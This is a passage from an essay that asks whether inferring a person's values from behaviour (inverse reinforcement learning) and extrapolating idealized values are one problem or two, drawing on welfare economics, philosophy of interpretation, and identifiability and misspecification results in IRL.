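The case for treating the two problems as distinct starts with Clippy, a robot Carlsmith uses to show what people lack. Its programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" in a part of its architecture that he calls a utility function slot. By Theorem 1, someone who only watches Clippy through a window can't tell whether it is a clumsy maker of paperclips or an expert bender of wire, but they could find out by opening the casing. Clippy's behaviour is evidence of its values but doesn't constitute them, so the observer's only problem is underdetermination.

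Extrapolating Clippy's values is easy and almost pointless. A subjectivist who wants to know what is valuable relative to Clippy doesn't need to consult an improved version of Clippy, because the slot that holds its values already contains the answer.

Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, only a tangle of beliefs, desires, habits and procedures, though he admits that this could be disputed. Idealizing subjectivism puts the tangle through an idealizing procedure, and the result serves the same purpose as Clippy's slot. Somebody who infers the wrong goal for Clippy has missed something that was already there, but on this view somebody who idealizes Mara in an unusual way had no earlier answer to miss.

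Even reading the slot requires a little interpretation. Suppose the programmers had instead written "minimize paperclips" and connected it to a planner that always does the reverse of the slot's instruction. This Clippy would behave exactly like the original. Someone who read only the slot would conclude that it hates paperclips, but someone who traced the connections would probably say that it pursues them, on the assumption that an agent's goal is what its machinery steers it towards. Hardly anyone would dispute that assumption, but with Mara we need much larger ones, which reasonable people do dispute.

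### Do observers find values or define them?

The contrast with Clippy holds only if people have values for IRL to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges several assumptions behind that idea: that people approximately maximize expected utility, that a reward function can represent their preferences, and that preferences adequately represent their values. It stresses that people construct their preferences. If Mara first forms a view about moving abroad when somebody asks her, she may have had no earlier preference for IRL to recover.

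Armstrong's later work also moves away from the assumption that values are there to find. He defines a person's preferences by features of her mental models, though he says "the universe does not compel us to do so". He thinks we construct the resulting utility function. He objects that the moral theories that posit one correct utility function give no effective method for finding it.

One commenter on Armstrong's agenda goes further, arguing that people are clusters of atoms and have preferences only under some simplified description of those atoms. On this view, once we have chosen a model of a person and a procedure for learning her values, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the results against. The commenter finds this liberating and thinks we should aim to model people as they want to be modelled, but admits that the view creates a public relations problem. Armstrong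 suggested the weaker claim that people have no actual *consistent* preferences, which still allows that a machine that models Mara as longing for agony is wrong about her. On the commenter's view, the machine's only possible error is failing to match the model its designers chose.

On the commenter's view, inference constitutes a person's values, just as idealization does for a subjectivist. Trying to model people as they want to be modelled also leads to a familiar circle, since we need a model of Mara to find out how she wants us to model her. Extrapolation need not constitute values, because someone who believes in independent facts about value can use reflection to detect them. Both methods can therefore be understood as either constituting values or detecting them.

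| | Inferring values from behaviour | Extrapolating values |
|---|---|---|
| The method looks for values that exist without it | Working out Clippy's goal through the window | Reflecting in order to recognize what is good anyway |
| The method helps to make the values what they are | The commenter's view of value learning | Idealizing subjectivism |

A reader of *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* defends the upper row. The reader prefers a happy and meaningful life to one of pure agony, and says that anyone who denies this is wrong about the facts. On this account, assigning numbers to preferences is like assigning numbers to temperatures. A scale could give hotter things lower numbers, but some things would still be hotter than others. The post's author replied that a generic outside observer would not find any specific set of preferences in us, but that it is enough for us to find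 them through our own empathy and self-reflection.

The temperature comparison is persuasive about agony. We can tell which of two objects is hotter by seeing which way heat flows between them, without choosing a scale. If suffering plays a similar role, it excludes reward functions on which Mara loves to suffer. (Davidson used temperature scales to make a related point, that rival interpretations may record the same facts in different units, like Fahrenheit and Celsius.) But the comparison doesn't help with the cigarette. Mara really does enjoy it in the evening and dread it in the morning, and the two readings disagree about how much each should count. There may well be facts about her strongest preferences but none about some of the trade-offs between them.

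### Three further differences

Even if both methods construct values, they use different information. An extrapolation proposal can use Mara's memories, moods and brain states, while the observer in Theorem 1 has only her policy. Evidence from her brain might count against the indifferent planner in the theorem's proof. For instance, scientists might find a signal that tracks how much she expects to enjoy an episode, and find that altering it changes her choice. The theorem alone therefore can't show that someone with such evidence would be unable to determine her values. They would still need a standard for deciding which brain states count as valuing something. Lewis gave his interpreter every physical fact about Karl and still needed the principle of charity. IRL researchers could also use brain data, so this difference concerns the theorem more than the two problems.

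Change over time seems more important. Two observers who assume different planners are still looking at the same Mara, but two idealizations can produce people with different memories and attachments. Carlsmith imagines bliss machines whose regular users come to regard their time inside as the highest good, because their brains receive strong rewards of the same kind as those from travel or romantic love. Anyone who idealizes Mara has to decide whether she tries one, which isn't necessary for someone who only wants to know what she values today.

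Armstrong's proposal aims to capture a person's preferences around a particular moment. He accepts that a selfish or bigoted person's utility function will be selfish or bigoted, and he would correct only what rests on mistakes of fact. CEV also depends on who that person would become after growing up further in the company of others. An assumption about how well someone plans doesn't determine which of their present values they should outgrow.

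CEV also has to combine many people's values. Even if Mara's and Tom's values were each determinate, CEV would need a rule for weighing them against each other, and the person whose values were outweighed wouldn't have made a mistake. Armstrong leaves this task out of his agenda, though he mentions adding up people's utility functions with suitable weights and suggests first removing any preferences for other people to do badly. The need for a rule gives CEV another source of indeterminacy. But a machine that used IRL to infer two people's values and tried to serve both would need one too, so this doesn't affect whether the two problems are the same for one person.

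### What different views of value imply

Whether there is one problem or two depends partly on what makes claims about value true. *Realists* hold that these claims are made true by facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. For them, reflection is a way of measuring those facts, like Enoch's watch, so if two idealizations disagree, at least one is wrong. Neither IRL nor extrapolation need then involve indeterminacy. But they investigate different facts, because IRL is used to find out what Mara wants, while extrapolation uses what she would want as evidence of what is good. If she wants the wrong things, even a complete solution to IRL wouldn't establish what is good. Realism therefore supports the view that these are two problems with the same kind of gap between the evidence and the facts.

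*Idealizing subjectivists* can draw the sharpest contrast between the two problems. If Mara's present desires are psychological facts, IRL faces underdetermination, because her behavior doesn't settle what those desires are. Where equally good extrapolation procedures give different results, there is no fact about what her idealized desires are, so extrapolation faces indeterminacy. But the contrast weakens if her present desires are as tangled as Carlsmith suggests, because there may be no fact about some of them either, and IRL would then face indeterminacy too.

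*Interpretivism* best supports the view that there is a single problem. It holds that to have a desire is to be credited with it by the best interpretation. Lewis, Davidson and Dennett all held roughly this view. An interpretivist needs a standard of error both to say what Mara wants now and to say what an improved Mara would want. Whether indeterminacy follows depends on how often interpretations tie for best. Quine's argument suggests that ties are everywhere, while Lewis expected serious ties only where people are too inconsistent for any interpretation to fit well. If no further constraint favours Reading A or Reading B, an interpretivist has to accept that there is no fact about whether taking Mara's cigarettes away gives her what she wants.

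## What did welfare economics find when it faced both problems together?

A government considering a ban on Mara's evening cigarette needs some view of what is good for her, whether or not there is a fact about what she wants. *Welfare economics* is the branch of economics that supplies such views. Welfare economists traditionally assumed that people choose consistently, and counted a policy as good for someone if it gave her what she would choose. Behavioural economists then collected evidence that people often choose inconsistently. Many of them tried to keep the old standard by working out what people would choose without their mistakes. To do this, they have to infer preferences from flawed choices, as in IRL, and describe an improved chooser, as in extrapolation.

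*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with an experiment on coffee mugs. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked one group of students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. They gave another group the mug first and asked at what prices they would sell it. Students in both groups went home with either a mug or money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. The usual explanation is that losing something matters more to people than gaining it. Already owning a mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

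### Removing the mistakes

Many behavioural economists respond with what Infante and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman, call *preference purification*. They treat a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes, reconstruct the *latent preferences* she would have acted on if she had reasoned properly, and measure her welfare by those. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularized "nudges", take proper reasoning to require full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

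Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, whose method Infante and colleagues describe, recover people's preferences by first making assumptions about where their mistakes lie. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads three times, and Tom prefers a bet that pays $10 on tails to one that pays $11 on heads. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people prefer more money to less and a higher chance of a better outcome to a lower one, so Tom must think tails is more likely. Since the coin is fair, his belief is a "revealed mistake in beliefs", and his purified preference is for the $11 bet, which he would have chosen if he had known the odds. But Tom could make the same choice without any mistake if he knew the odds and simply enjoyed backing tails after a run of heads, so we can't tell from his bets alone which account is right.

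Han Bleichrodt and colleagues developed a method for cases such as a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient who earlier gave inconsistent answers to questions about medical risks. They fit *cumulative prospect theory*, a model in which people weight probabilities unevenly and feel losses more strongly than gains, to those answers. They then remove both distortions so the doctor can maximize the patient's expected utility. In IRL terms, they assume a biased planner, infer the reward function and give it to a perfect planner.

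Infante and colleagues question whether the distortions are errors. In this model, people make the choices described in the Allais paradox because the step from a 99% chance to certainty feels larger than the step from 10% to 11%. But the experimenter has just told people the probabilities, and they would presumably repeat the numbers correctly if asked. They behave as if they had false beliefs only if judged by expected utility theory.

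Some choices are clearly mistakes. Energy companies sell identical electricity at different prices, and many customers fail to pick the cheapest tariff. Infante and colleagues accept that this is an error, because the prices rank the tariffs independently of anyone's judgement. The options of a mug and $5 have no such independent ranking.

### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues mainly object that purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell. The shell gives the agent bad information and carries out its decisions badly, and purification is supposed to recover what the agent wanted. They argue that psychology gives us no reason to believe in such an agent. Rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do. Identifying the agent with slow, reflective thinking doesn't help much. Reflection evolved later than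 fast, automatic thinking, and if it developed as an addition to automatic thinking, we have little reason to expect it to rank every option unaided.

Infante and colleagues make their best argument with the example of a cafeteria. Joe takes cream cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is like Joe, but he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and he knows every published fact. He knows how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. He still has to weigh pleasure against health, and Infante and colleagues know of no argument that a formula for this exists. If his reasoning leaves the question open, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is in front, as Joe does.

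This is awkward for extrapolation, because SuperReasoner already has most of what Arbital's version of CEV would give him. His wishes about what sort of person to be might settle how to weigh pleasure against health. But if they don't, his choice of lunch can still depend on where the cafeteria puts the cake, even though he knows everything and reasons perfectly.

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, shows that purification isn't justified even if a fully rational person must have consistent preferences. One argument for that requirement, which Thoma accepts for the sake of argument, is that a person who pays to swap cake for fruit and back again will lose money. Suppose Mara is choosing between a small, tasteful flat near her work and a large, tacky one near the woods, and she prefers one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Rationality may require her to settle on a ranking, but it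 doesn't follow that there is one particular ranking she ought to choose. Until she settles on one, it may be indeterminate which flat is better for her. An economist who picks a ranking for her and calls it her latent preference commits the precision fallacy.

Hausman replied to Infante and colleagues that purification doesn't need an inner agent. His example, recounted in Beck's *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (2022), is a woman who cares about her health but occasionally goes on sugar binges and immediately regrets them. Hausman thinks we can say she would prefer fruit to cake if she were fully rational, whatever psychological process produced her attitudes. Beck develops this idea by defining purified preferences as those a person would have if she met certain standards of coherence.

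This answers the psychological objection, because a standard can apply to someone even if no part of her mind meets it. But the woman could become coherent in more than one way. She could stop bingeing, or she could care a little less about her health and stop regretting the binges. Hausman's verdict is plausible because we trust the woman's regret, just as we tend to trust Mara at breakfast.

### Counting only what all frames agree on

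Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge welfare without first deciding which choices reveal someone's real preferences. They call x *unambiguously chosen* over y if the person never chooses y when x is available. A *frame* is any feature of the situation that may affect her choice but that the economist treats as irrelevant to her welfare. If A is the set of options, f is the frame and C(A, f) contains whatever she is willing to choose, the criterion is roughly

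$$x \,P^{*}\, y \iff y \notin C(A,f) \ \text{ for every admissible } (A,f) \text{ with } x, y \in A$$

The criterion can give a useful answer even for Francene, who pays to swap her holiday tickets around a circle of three cities. Suppose she chooses New York when offered all three at once. Her preference for Los Angeles over New York is then no longer unambiguous, because she chose New York when Los Angeles was available. San Francisco is still unambiguously better than Los Angeles, and New York than San Francisco, so no city is unambiguously better than New York.

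Mara and the mug show where the criterion gives no answer. Suppose that she values the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling. (The real figures are medians from separate groups, so they don't describe any one student.)

| Money on offer | Her choice in the choosing frame | Her choice in the selling frame | What is better for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Mug | Mug | Mug |
| $5 | Money | Mug | No answer |
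| $9 | Money | Money | Money |

A friend who has to give Mara either the mug or $5 can't use this table to choose. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that the criterion can't settle every case, but say that it allows "principled refinements", such as excluding choices that people make when something impairs their ability to notice information, process it or do what they intend. If we exclude the selling frame because fear of loss clouds Mara's judgement, the $5 is better for her, but if we exclude the choosing frame because people can't appreciate a mug until they own it, the mug is better. In both cases we have decided where her planner goes wrong. The verdict on her cigarette likewise depends on whether we exclude her evening choices or her morning ones.

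Because the criterion requires unanimity, admitting another frame can remove verdicts but never add them. If we admit a frame in which a salesman has just persuaded Mara that the mug is unlucky, and she takes $2 instead, the verdict in the first row disappears. Someone also has to decide what counts as a frame. As Thoma notes, a restaurant's decor may change the experience of eating there, in which case it is part of what the diner is choosing rather than a frame.

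*On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma 2020) describes a narrower test for mistakes that Bernheim later proposed. Under this test, a choice is a mistake only if the person's understanding of her options conflicts with information available to her and she would otherwise have chosen differently. The test leaves less to the economist's judgement but corrects fewer choices. The choosers and sellers need not have misunderstood anything about the mugs, so both frames would normally remain and the $5 case would still have no answer. Read literally, the test doesn't even correct Yudkowsky's Fred, who guesses the wrong box but has no information that the diamond is in the other one.

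### Informed preferences and ideal ones

In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (*Philosophy of Science*), Fumagalli (2025) argues that critics have set too high a standard for purified preferences. He distinguishes a person's actual preferences from two kinds of improved preference. *Ideal* preferences are those she would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. *Informed* preferences are those she is able to form from accurate information and considered judgement, and they need not be completely informed or perfectly consistent. He defends the view that satisfying informed preferences is what makes someone's life go well.

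He answers the objection about inner agents much as Beck does, because his conditions apply to a person's preferences and not to the process that formed them. To the objection that economists can't reconstruct informed preferences, he replies that inconsistency is rarely widespread enough to prevent it. Economists can start from the choices that are consistent, and experiments show that people are often willing to revise circular preferences once they notice them. When framing changes how much someone would pay, economists can still give upper and lower limits for the amount.

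These replies work well for Francene but don't help Mara's friend, because limits of $3.12 and $7.12 leave the choice between the mug and $5 unresolved. Fumagalli also argues that informed, consistent preferences tend to serve people better, since people with false beliefs often fail to reach their own goals and people with circular preferences can be led into guaranteed losses. That is a good reason to correct some mistakes, but not a basis for choosing between two well-informed valuations. He lets the required amount of information vary with the person and the choice, so somebody still has to set that idealization parameter.

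Fumagalli's defence gives extrapolation little support. He calls the ideal version "untenable" and cites the doubts of Loeb, Rosati and Sobel about whether a fully informed self could speak for the actual one. Telling Fred where the diamond is would give him an informed preference, but giving him extra neurons, as CEV might, goes well beyond what Fumagalli defends.

### Correcting means and leaving ends alone

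Thoma asks what economists can do if they want to avoid paternalism, by which she means replacing a person's own view of her interests with somebody else's. She argues that purification faces a dilemma. If latent preferences are actual mental states, everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against her own better judgement, which is implausible in cases like the Allais paradox. If they are only what a person would prefer in other circumstances, they may have little to do with her present interests. For example, someone who already knew everything in print might have no desire to read, but that is no reason to keep books from an ignorant person who loves them.

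Thoma's solution starts from a person's more basic desires about features of her options, such as a flat's size or its distance from work. To choose, she combines these desires into a preference, which she can do badly by her own standards. If she chooses the same way in every frame, her desires probably favour that option. If her choices vary and she hasn't misunderstood anything, her desires may be too vague to favour one option. This gives Bernheim and Rangel's criterion a rationale that doesn't assume an inner agent, and explains why the criterion should sometimes give no answer.

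An economist who follows Thoma can correct people's choice of means but has to leave their ends alone. Bernheim and Rangel's framework can still yield recommendations in some cases, and Thoma's example is default settings for pension plans. But if Mara switches between the two flats without losing anything by it, making her choose one would correct something that isn't against her interests. Thoma suspects that economists who insist on an answer in such cases bring in their own values, for instance by assuming that people really want the healthier snack. She thinks it may be legitimate for economists to favour health if they do so openly and under democratic control.

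The division between means and ends closely matches the one between planner and reward function. Thoma requires the reasoning that improves a person's preferences to leave their fundamental desires unchanged. If Mara's altruism is fundamental, her idealization can't include Carlsmith's novel. But the same rule would exclude a year on a malaria ward if it gave her a new concern for strangers, and much of what CEV means by growing up farther together.

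Fumagalli objects that a desire can still be criticized even if deliberation starts from it. Thoma herself raises a different doubt, asking why, if we defer to people who are wrong about what is good for them, we shouldn't also defer to them when they are wrong about how to get it.

### A policy standard or a definition of value

Economists can accept a welfare standard with gaps and imperfections that would trouble a philosopher, because many of them aren't trying to say what makes something good for a person. Bernheim explains that the framework he developed with Rangel defines welfare directly in terms of choice, without reference to well-being or underlying objectives. A government might adopt that standard because it respects people's autonomy, or because it doubts that officials know better.

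Infante and colleagues would even accept a version of purification that wasn't meant to discover latent preferences. They compare it to a model of unemployment in which every job seeker has one home. Some people have two homes and some have none, so the economist has to classify them somewhat arbitrarily. A doctor could make similar choices when tidying up an unconscious patient's answers. But an idealizing subjectivist can't choose the procedure so arbitrarily, because on that view an arbitrary setting would make Mara's values arbitrary. The same worry applies to Fumagalli, who takes the satisfaction of informed preferences to constitute welfare.

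Someone who wants CEV only as a safe goal for a machine is closer to the economists. That person could adapt Bernheim and Rangel's criterion and count one outcome as better for Mara only if every admissible idealization of her prefers it, although requiring such agreement has already failed to settle what she should do with her $10,000. The list of admissible idealizations would matter as much as the list of frames does, and the evidence would be worse, since nobody can watch her idealized selves choose the way an economist can watch Mara choose in two frames.

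Robert Sugden, a critic of purification, proposes to avoid both problems by measuring people's opportunities. On his criterion, Mara is better off if she gains an option and loses none, so nobody has to infer her preferences or improve them. In *Preferences versus opportunities*, Fumagalli (2022) objects that this criterion can't compare two sets of options unless one contains the other. It also doesn't help a cafeteria manager decide where to put the cake, because customers have the same options either way. The manager still has to put it somewhere, and Joe will eat whatever is in front. Governments can leave many such questions to the people concerned, but a machine powerful enough to carry out CEV would arrange far more of Joe's surroundings than a cafeteria manager does.

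## How far do more data and a nearly correct assumption get us?

An economist can watch Mara choose with a mug already in her hands and without one. An experimenter who could change her surroundings at will would learn much more, and such experiments do remove some of the ambiguity in IRL. We might also hope that a nearly correct planner model will give nearly correct values. Researchers have studied both hopes mathematically, with mixed results.

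### What new surroundings reveal

Suppose an observer knows exactly how Mara plans, and knows that she gives tomorrow's reward 0.9 times the weight of today's. She goes to bed early. A rested morning may be worth 1 unit to her, or being in bed may be worth 0.9 units and the morning nothing. Both reward functions make going to bed worth 0.9 on an ordinary night, so watching more ordinary nights can't show which one is hers. A night when the neighbours' party makes sleep impossible could, because Mara would then have a reason to go to bed only if she likes being in bed.

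Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of ambiguity *experimental* and contrast it with *representational* ambiguity, which no experiment can remove. Multiplying every reward by a positive number or adding a constant never changes what an optimal agent does, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 describe the same incentives as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Experiments also can't rule out a reward function that is the same everywhere, because it makes all behaviour optimal.

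Their example of experimental ambiguity is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also care a little about a square y and pass through it when doing so doesn't lengthen the path to x. The experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, it cares about y, and the experimenter can use the distances to infer how much.

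Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can connect the states in any way. The experimenter finds the agent's best state by offering choices between pairs of states and keeping the winners, and finds the worst state similarly. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is close to indifferent. Every experiment tests all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states and a tolerance of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 21 experiments are enough: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven to place the others.

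Real experimenters have less freedom. Amin and Singh simulated a case where the experimenter could only add walls to a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best method that used a single maze misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. Choosing a series of mazes, each meant to rule out as many reward functions as possible, worked much better.

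These agents plan perfectly. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents who follow the maximal causal entropy model, and write down every reward function f that fits a given policy π:

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

Here λ is the weight the agent puts on randomness, γ is the discount factor, and T gives the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The value the agent expects from each state onwards is v. Behaviour in one environment doesn't constrain v, so in a world with 100 states, 100 values of v remain unknown to the observer.

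An observer can recover a reward function up to an added constant by watching behaviour in two environments that share the reward function but have different discount factors or transition probabilities, provided the environments differ enough. If they are nearly alike, small errors in measuring the behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

An observer who sees someone in only one environment may not notice the problem until that environment changes. Suppose that Mara sleeps well on half the nights she goes to bed early. A reward function that adds 1,000 units for a good night and subtracts 1,000 for a bad one fits her behaviour as well as one without these amounts, because they cancel on average. If she buys a mattress that raises her chance of a good night to 60%, the amounts add an average of 200 units to the reward for going to bed early. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues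 (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove more generally that wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward function that fitted perfectly before can imply any expected reward. Their result requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action.

They also show that combining two data sources narrows the possibilities whenever each source rules out something the other allows. Within a single environment, however, most sources leave similar ambiguities, so asking Mara to compare recorded evenings may add less than watching her in a new flat.

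Later work has extended these limits without removing them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar limit for much more general state spaces, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that the ambiguity comes from the model, so a better estimation method cannot avoid it. Fixing part of the answer beforehand can. A single environment is enough if the observer already knows some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state, a condition that Rawat and Rust cite from van der Laan and colleagues. In Mara's case, the observer would have to know a way of spending each evening that has exactly zero value to her.

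### What the observer still has to assume

All of these results take the planner as given. Amin and Singh assume an optimal agent, while Cao and colleagues assume the entropy model and a known λ. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume the data come from the process the algorithm assumes, and that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

Observing Mara in more environments doesn't remove the need for this assumption, because reversing the signs of both her planner and her reward function fits her behaviour equally well in every environment.

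Observations from different environments can still count against a particular planner model. Suppose Mara watches another episode on eight evenings out of ten when the television is in her bedroom, but on only two out of ten when it is in the living room. With β = 1, the episode is 1.4 units better than sleep in the bedroom, as before, and 1.4 units worse in the living room. No single value fits both. The observer can conclude that a nearby screen distorts her choices, or that watching in bed is a different and better experience. Cao and colleagues' theorem allows for this case, because a reward function consistent with both environments may not exist. But the theorem doesn't settle whether to give up the planner model or the assumption that Mara values the same things in both rooms.

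### Running an extrapolation many times

We could try varying the settings of an extrapolation in the same way. Someone who could idealize Mara as often as they liked could ask each time what to do with her $10,000. In the invented case, she becomes an egoist if she reads Carlsmith's novel before working on the malaria ward, and stays an altruist if she works there first. There are five runs: neither experience, the ward alone, the novel alone, and both in either order. She gives the money away in three and keeps it in two.

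That doesn't make a strong case for giving 60%, because the count depends on which runs someone chose to list. Adding a run in which she reads the novel and then spends a week by the sea would tie the count at three each.

The novel also differs from the maze in a deeper way, because it changes what Mara wants. Cao and colleagues can combine two environments because they assume that the reward function is the same in both. The party next door changes what Mara does but not what she wants, so each new situation of that kind gives the observer another equation for the same unknown. The runs with and without the novel give two equations for one unknown only if we have already decided that there is something the novel either distorts or reveals.

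Stability across settings can therefore be evidence, but only given some view of which settings distort what Mara wants. If she wants the same thing when tired and when rested, that is reassuring because we think tiredness could have misled her. Agreement among all the runs would be less reassuring if they shared a setting that nobody thought to vary. Suppose every idealized Mara has a perfect memory, and perfect memory makes her unforgiving. They might all advise the real Mara to drop a friend who once let her down, and further runs with perfect memory would repeat the advice. A run with ordinary memory might not give that advice, but then somebody has to decide which kind of memory to trust.

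Repeated runs would still be useful. If the order of her reading never affected the $10,000 in any of them, nobody would need to settle the order for that decision.

### Errors that rescale and errors that reverse

Perhaps we don't need to identify the right planner exactly. Suppose Mara takes the bus home on 73% of evenings and walks on 27%. Under the Boltzmann assumption, she values the bus more than walking by ln(73/27)/β, which is about 1 unit if β is 1 and about 2 if β is 0.5. An observer who is wrong about β by a factor of two still correctly infers that she prefers the bus. Other mistakes about her planner have worse consequences.

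| What is true of Mara | What her choices then imply |
|---|---|
| β is 1 | The bus is better by 1 |
| β is 0.5 | The bus is better by 2 |
| β is 1, and she believes the walk takes 20 minutes longer than it does | Walking is better by 1 |
| β is 1, and she gives later benefits half their weight | Walking is better by 1 |

For the false belief, suppose each minute of walking costs her 0.1 units. Her error makes the walk look 2 units worse than it is, so correcting it turns a deficit of 1 into a lead of 1. For weak self-control, suppose the walk takes 3 units of effort tonight and brings a health benefit B later. Her choices imply that 0.5B − 3 = −1, so B is 4 and the walk is really worth 4 − 3 = 1. An observer who overlooked either fact would conclude that she prefers the bus. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that the learned reward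 can absorb people's beliefs and constraints if the model leaves out something that affects their choices.

Watching Mara for longer would only make the wrong answer more precise. The standard error on the 73% falls from about 4.4 percentage points after 100 evenings to about 0.44 after 10,000, but the observer is still estimating how much better the bus looks to her. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the same distinction more generally. Its error bounds apply within the assumed decision model. If people don't decide that way, the method still estimates a well-defined reward function, but it may not be theirs.

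By contrast, a wrong β only rescales the rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the resulting loss, as measured by the observer's model, by a constant times the square of the relative error in β. If the person's β is 10% above the assumed value, the loss is at most 0.01 times the constant, and if it is half the assumed value, the loss is at most 0.25 times the constant.

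Even a rescaling can matter when a machine compares preferences. Suppose Mara's β is 0.5 on weekdays, when she is tired, and 1 at weekends, and that she takes the bus 73% of the time on both. The bus is then worth 2 units more to her than the alternative on a weekday, and 1 unit more at a weekend. An observer who assumes β = 1 throughout would think the bus matters equally to her on both, and might save her only bus ticket for the weekend. Similarly, getting β wrong by a factor of two for Mara but not for Tom would give her half or twice her proper weight in any decision that adds up their values.

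### Which errors do the standard models tolerate?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate work out in general which errors are harmless. They call a planner model robust to an error if the observer is still guaranteed to infer a good enough reward function from unlimited data. "Good enough" can mean that the inferred function has the same best policies as the true one or, more strictly, that it ranks all policies in the same order.

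| Assumed planner | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | A wrong β |
| Maximal causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

The middle row supports Boltzmann rationality as a default, because assuming it still leads to the best policies for someone whose errors follow a quite different pattern. This holds only if the person's best action is also their most frequent one, so the guarantee doesn't cover Mara if her usual bus ride is a mistake.

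None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong probabilities for the outcomes of actions. At the time, Skalse and Abate classed an inferred reward function as either equivalent to the true one or not. They presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a reward function with similar consequences, but left the question for later.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 (the same ranking of policies) to 1 (the opposite ranking). Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. They prove that if the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, however small, the observer has no guarantee of getting closer than 0.5 to the true reward function. Both results cover all three standard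 models and require only mild conditions on the environment.

A calculation shows how such a small error can do so much damage. Suppose an observer assumes that Mara discounts by 0.99 per day. Take any reward function that fits her behaviour, and add a bonus of 990 units when she goes to bed early and a charge of 1,000 units the next day. In the evening, the two together are worth

$$990 - 1000\,\gamma$$

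With γ = 0.99 the bonus and the later charge cancel, so the altered reward function fits Mara's behaviour equally well and the observer can't exclude it. But if her real discount factor is 0.98, they add 10 units to going to bed when anyone evaluates her options with that factor. A charge of 990 and a later bonus of 1,000 would instead subtract 10 units. Both changes are far larger than the 1.4 units by which she seemed to prefer the episode. If the error in the discount factor is only 0.0001, amounts a hundred times larger have the same effect.

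Wrong probabilities have the same effect, because the amounts that cancelled when Mara had an even chance of sleeping well no longer cancel. If the observer assumes a 50% chance and the true chance is 51%, adding 1,000 for a good night and subtracting 1,000 for a bad one changes the expected value by 20 instead of 0.

Nobody thinks that Mara receives 990 units for going to bed and loses 1,000 the next day. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case, and that restricting the possible reward functions could remove the troublesome ones, provided the true one remains. This seems to me the right response to the theorem, though the restriction is another assumption about what people value. Excluding huge gains and losses that cancel is easy to accept, but allowing only very simple reward functions is harder to justify because people's values may not be simple.

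Their other main result concerns behaviour that differs slightly from the model's prediction for any reason. No model in which behaviour varies continuously with rewards, including Boltzmann rationality, can guarantee that a small difference in behaviour leads to a small error in the reward function. For example, if Mara picks one novel over another 50.1% of the time, a shift to 49.9% reverses the inferred preference. When these are her only options, the reversal counts as the maximum distance of 1, because the measure ignores the size of the rewards. With β = 1, the two novels differ by only 0.004 units, and mixing them up would hardly hurt her. The theorem is more worrying for someone who chooses almost at random, because with β = 0.001 the same percentages would imply a difference of 4 units.

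### When do small errors stay small?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although their first result is also negative. They consider a person with a continuous range of actions, such as the angles of a steering wheel, and an observer who infers the reward function that makes the recorded actions most likely. For any finite record and any planner model, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose reward function the observer infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

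The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the record. A driver might turn the wheel to 12.00 degrees more often than the model predicts, but not to 12.01 degrees. Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely to exist, so they look for a condition that excludes them.

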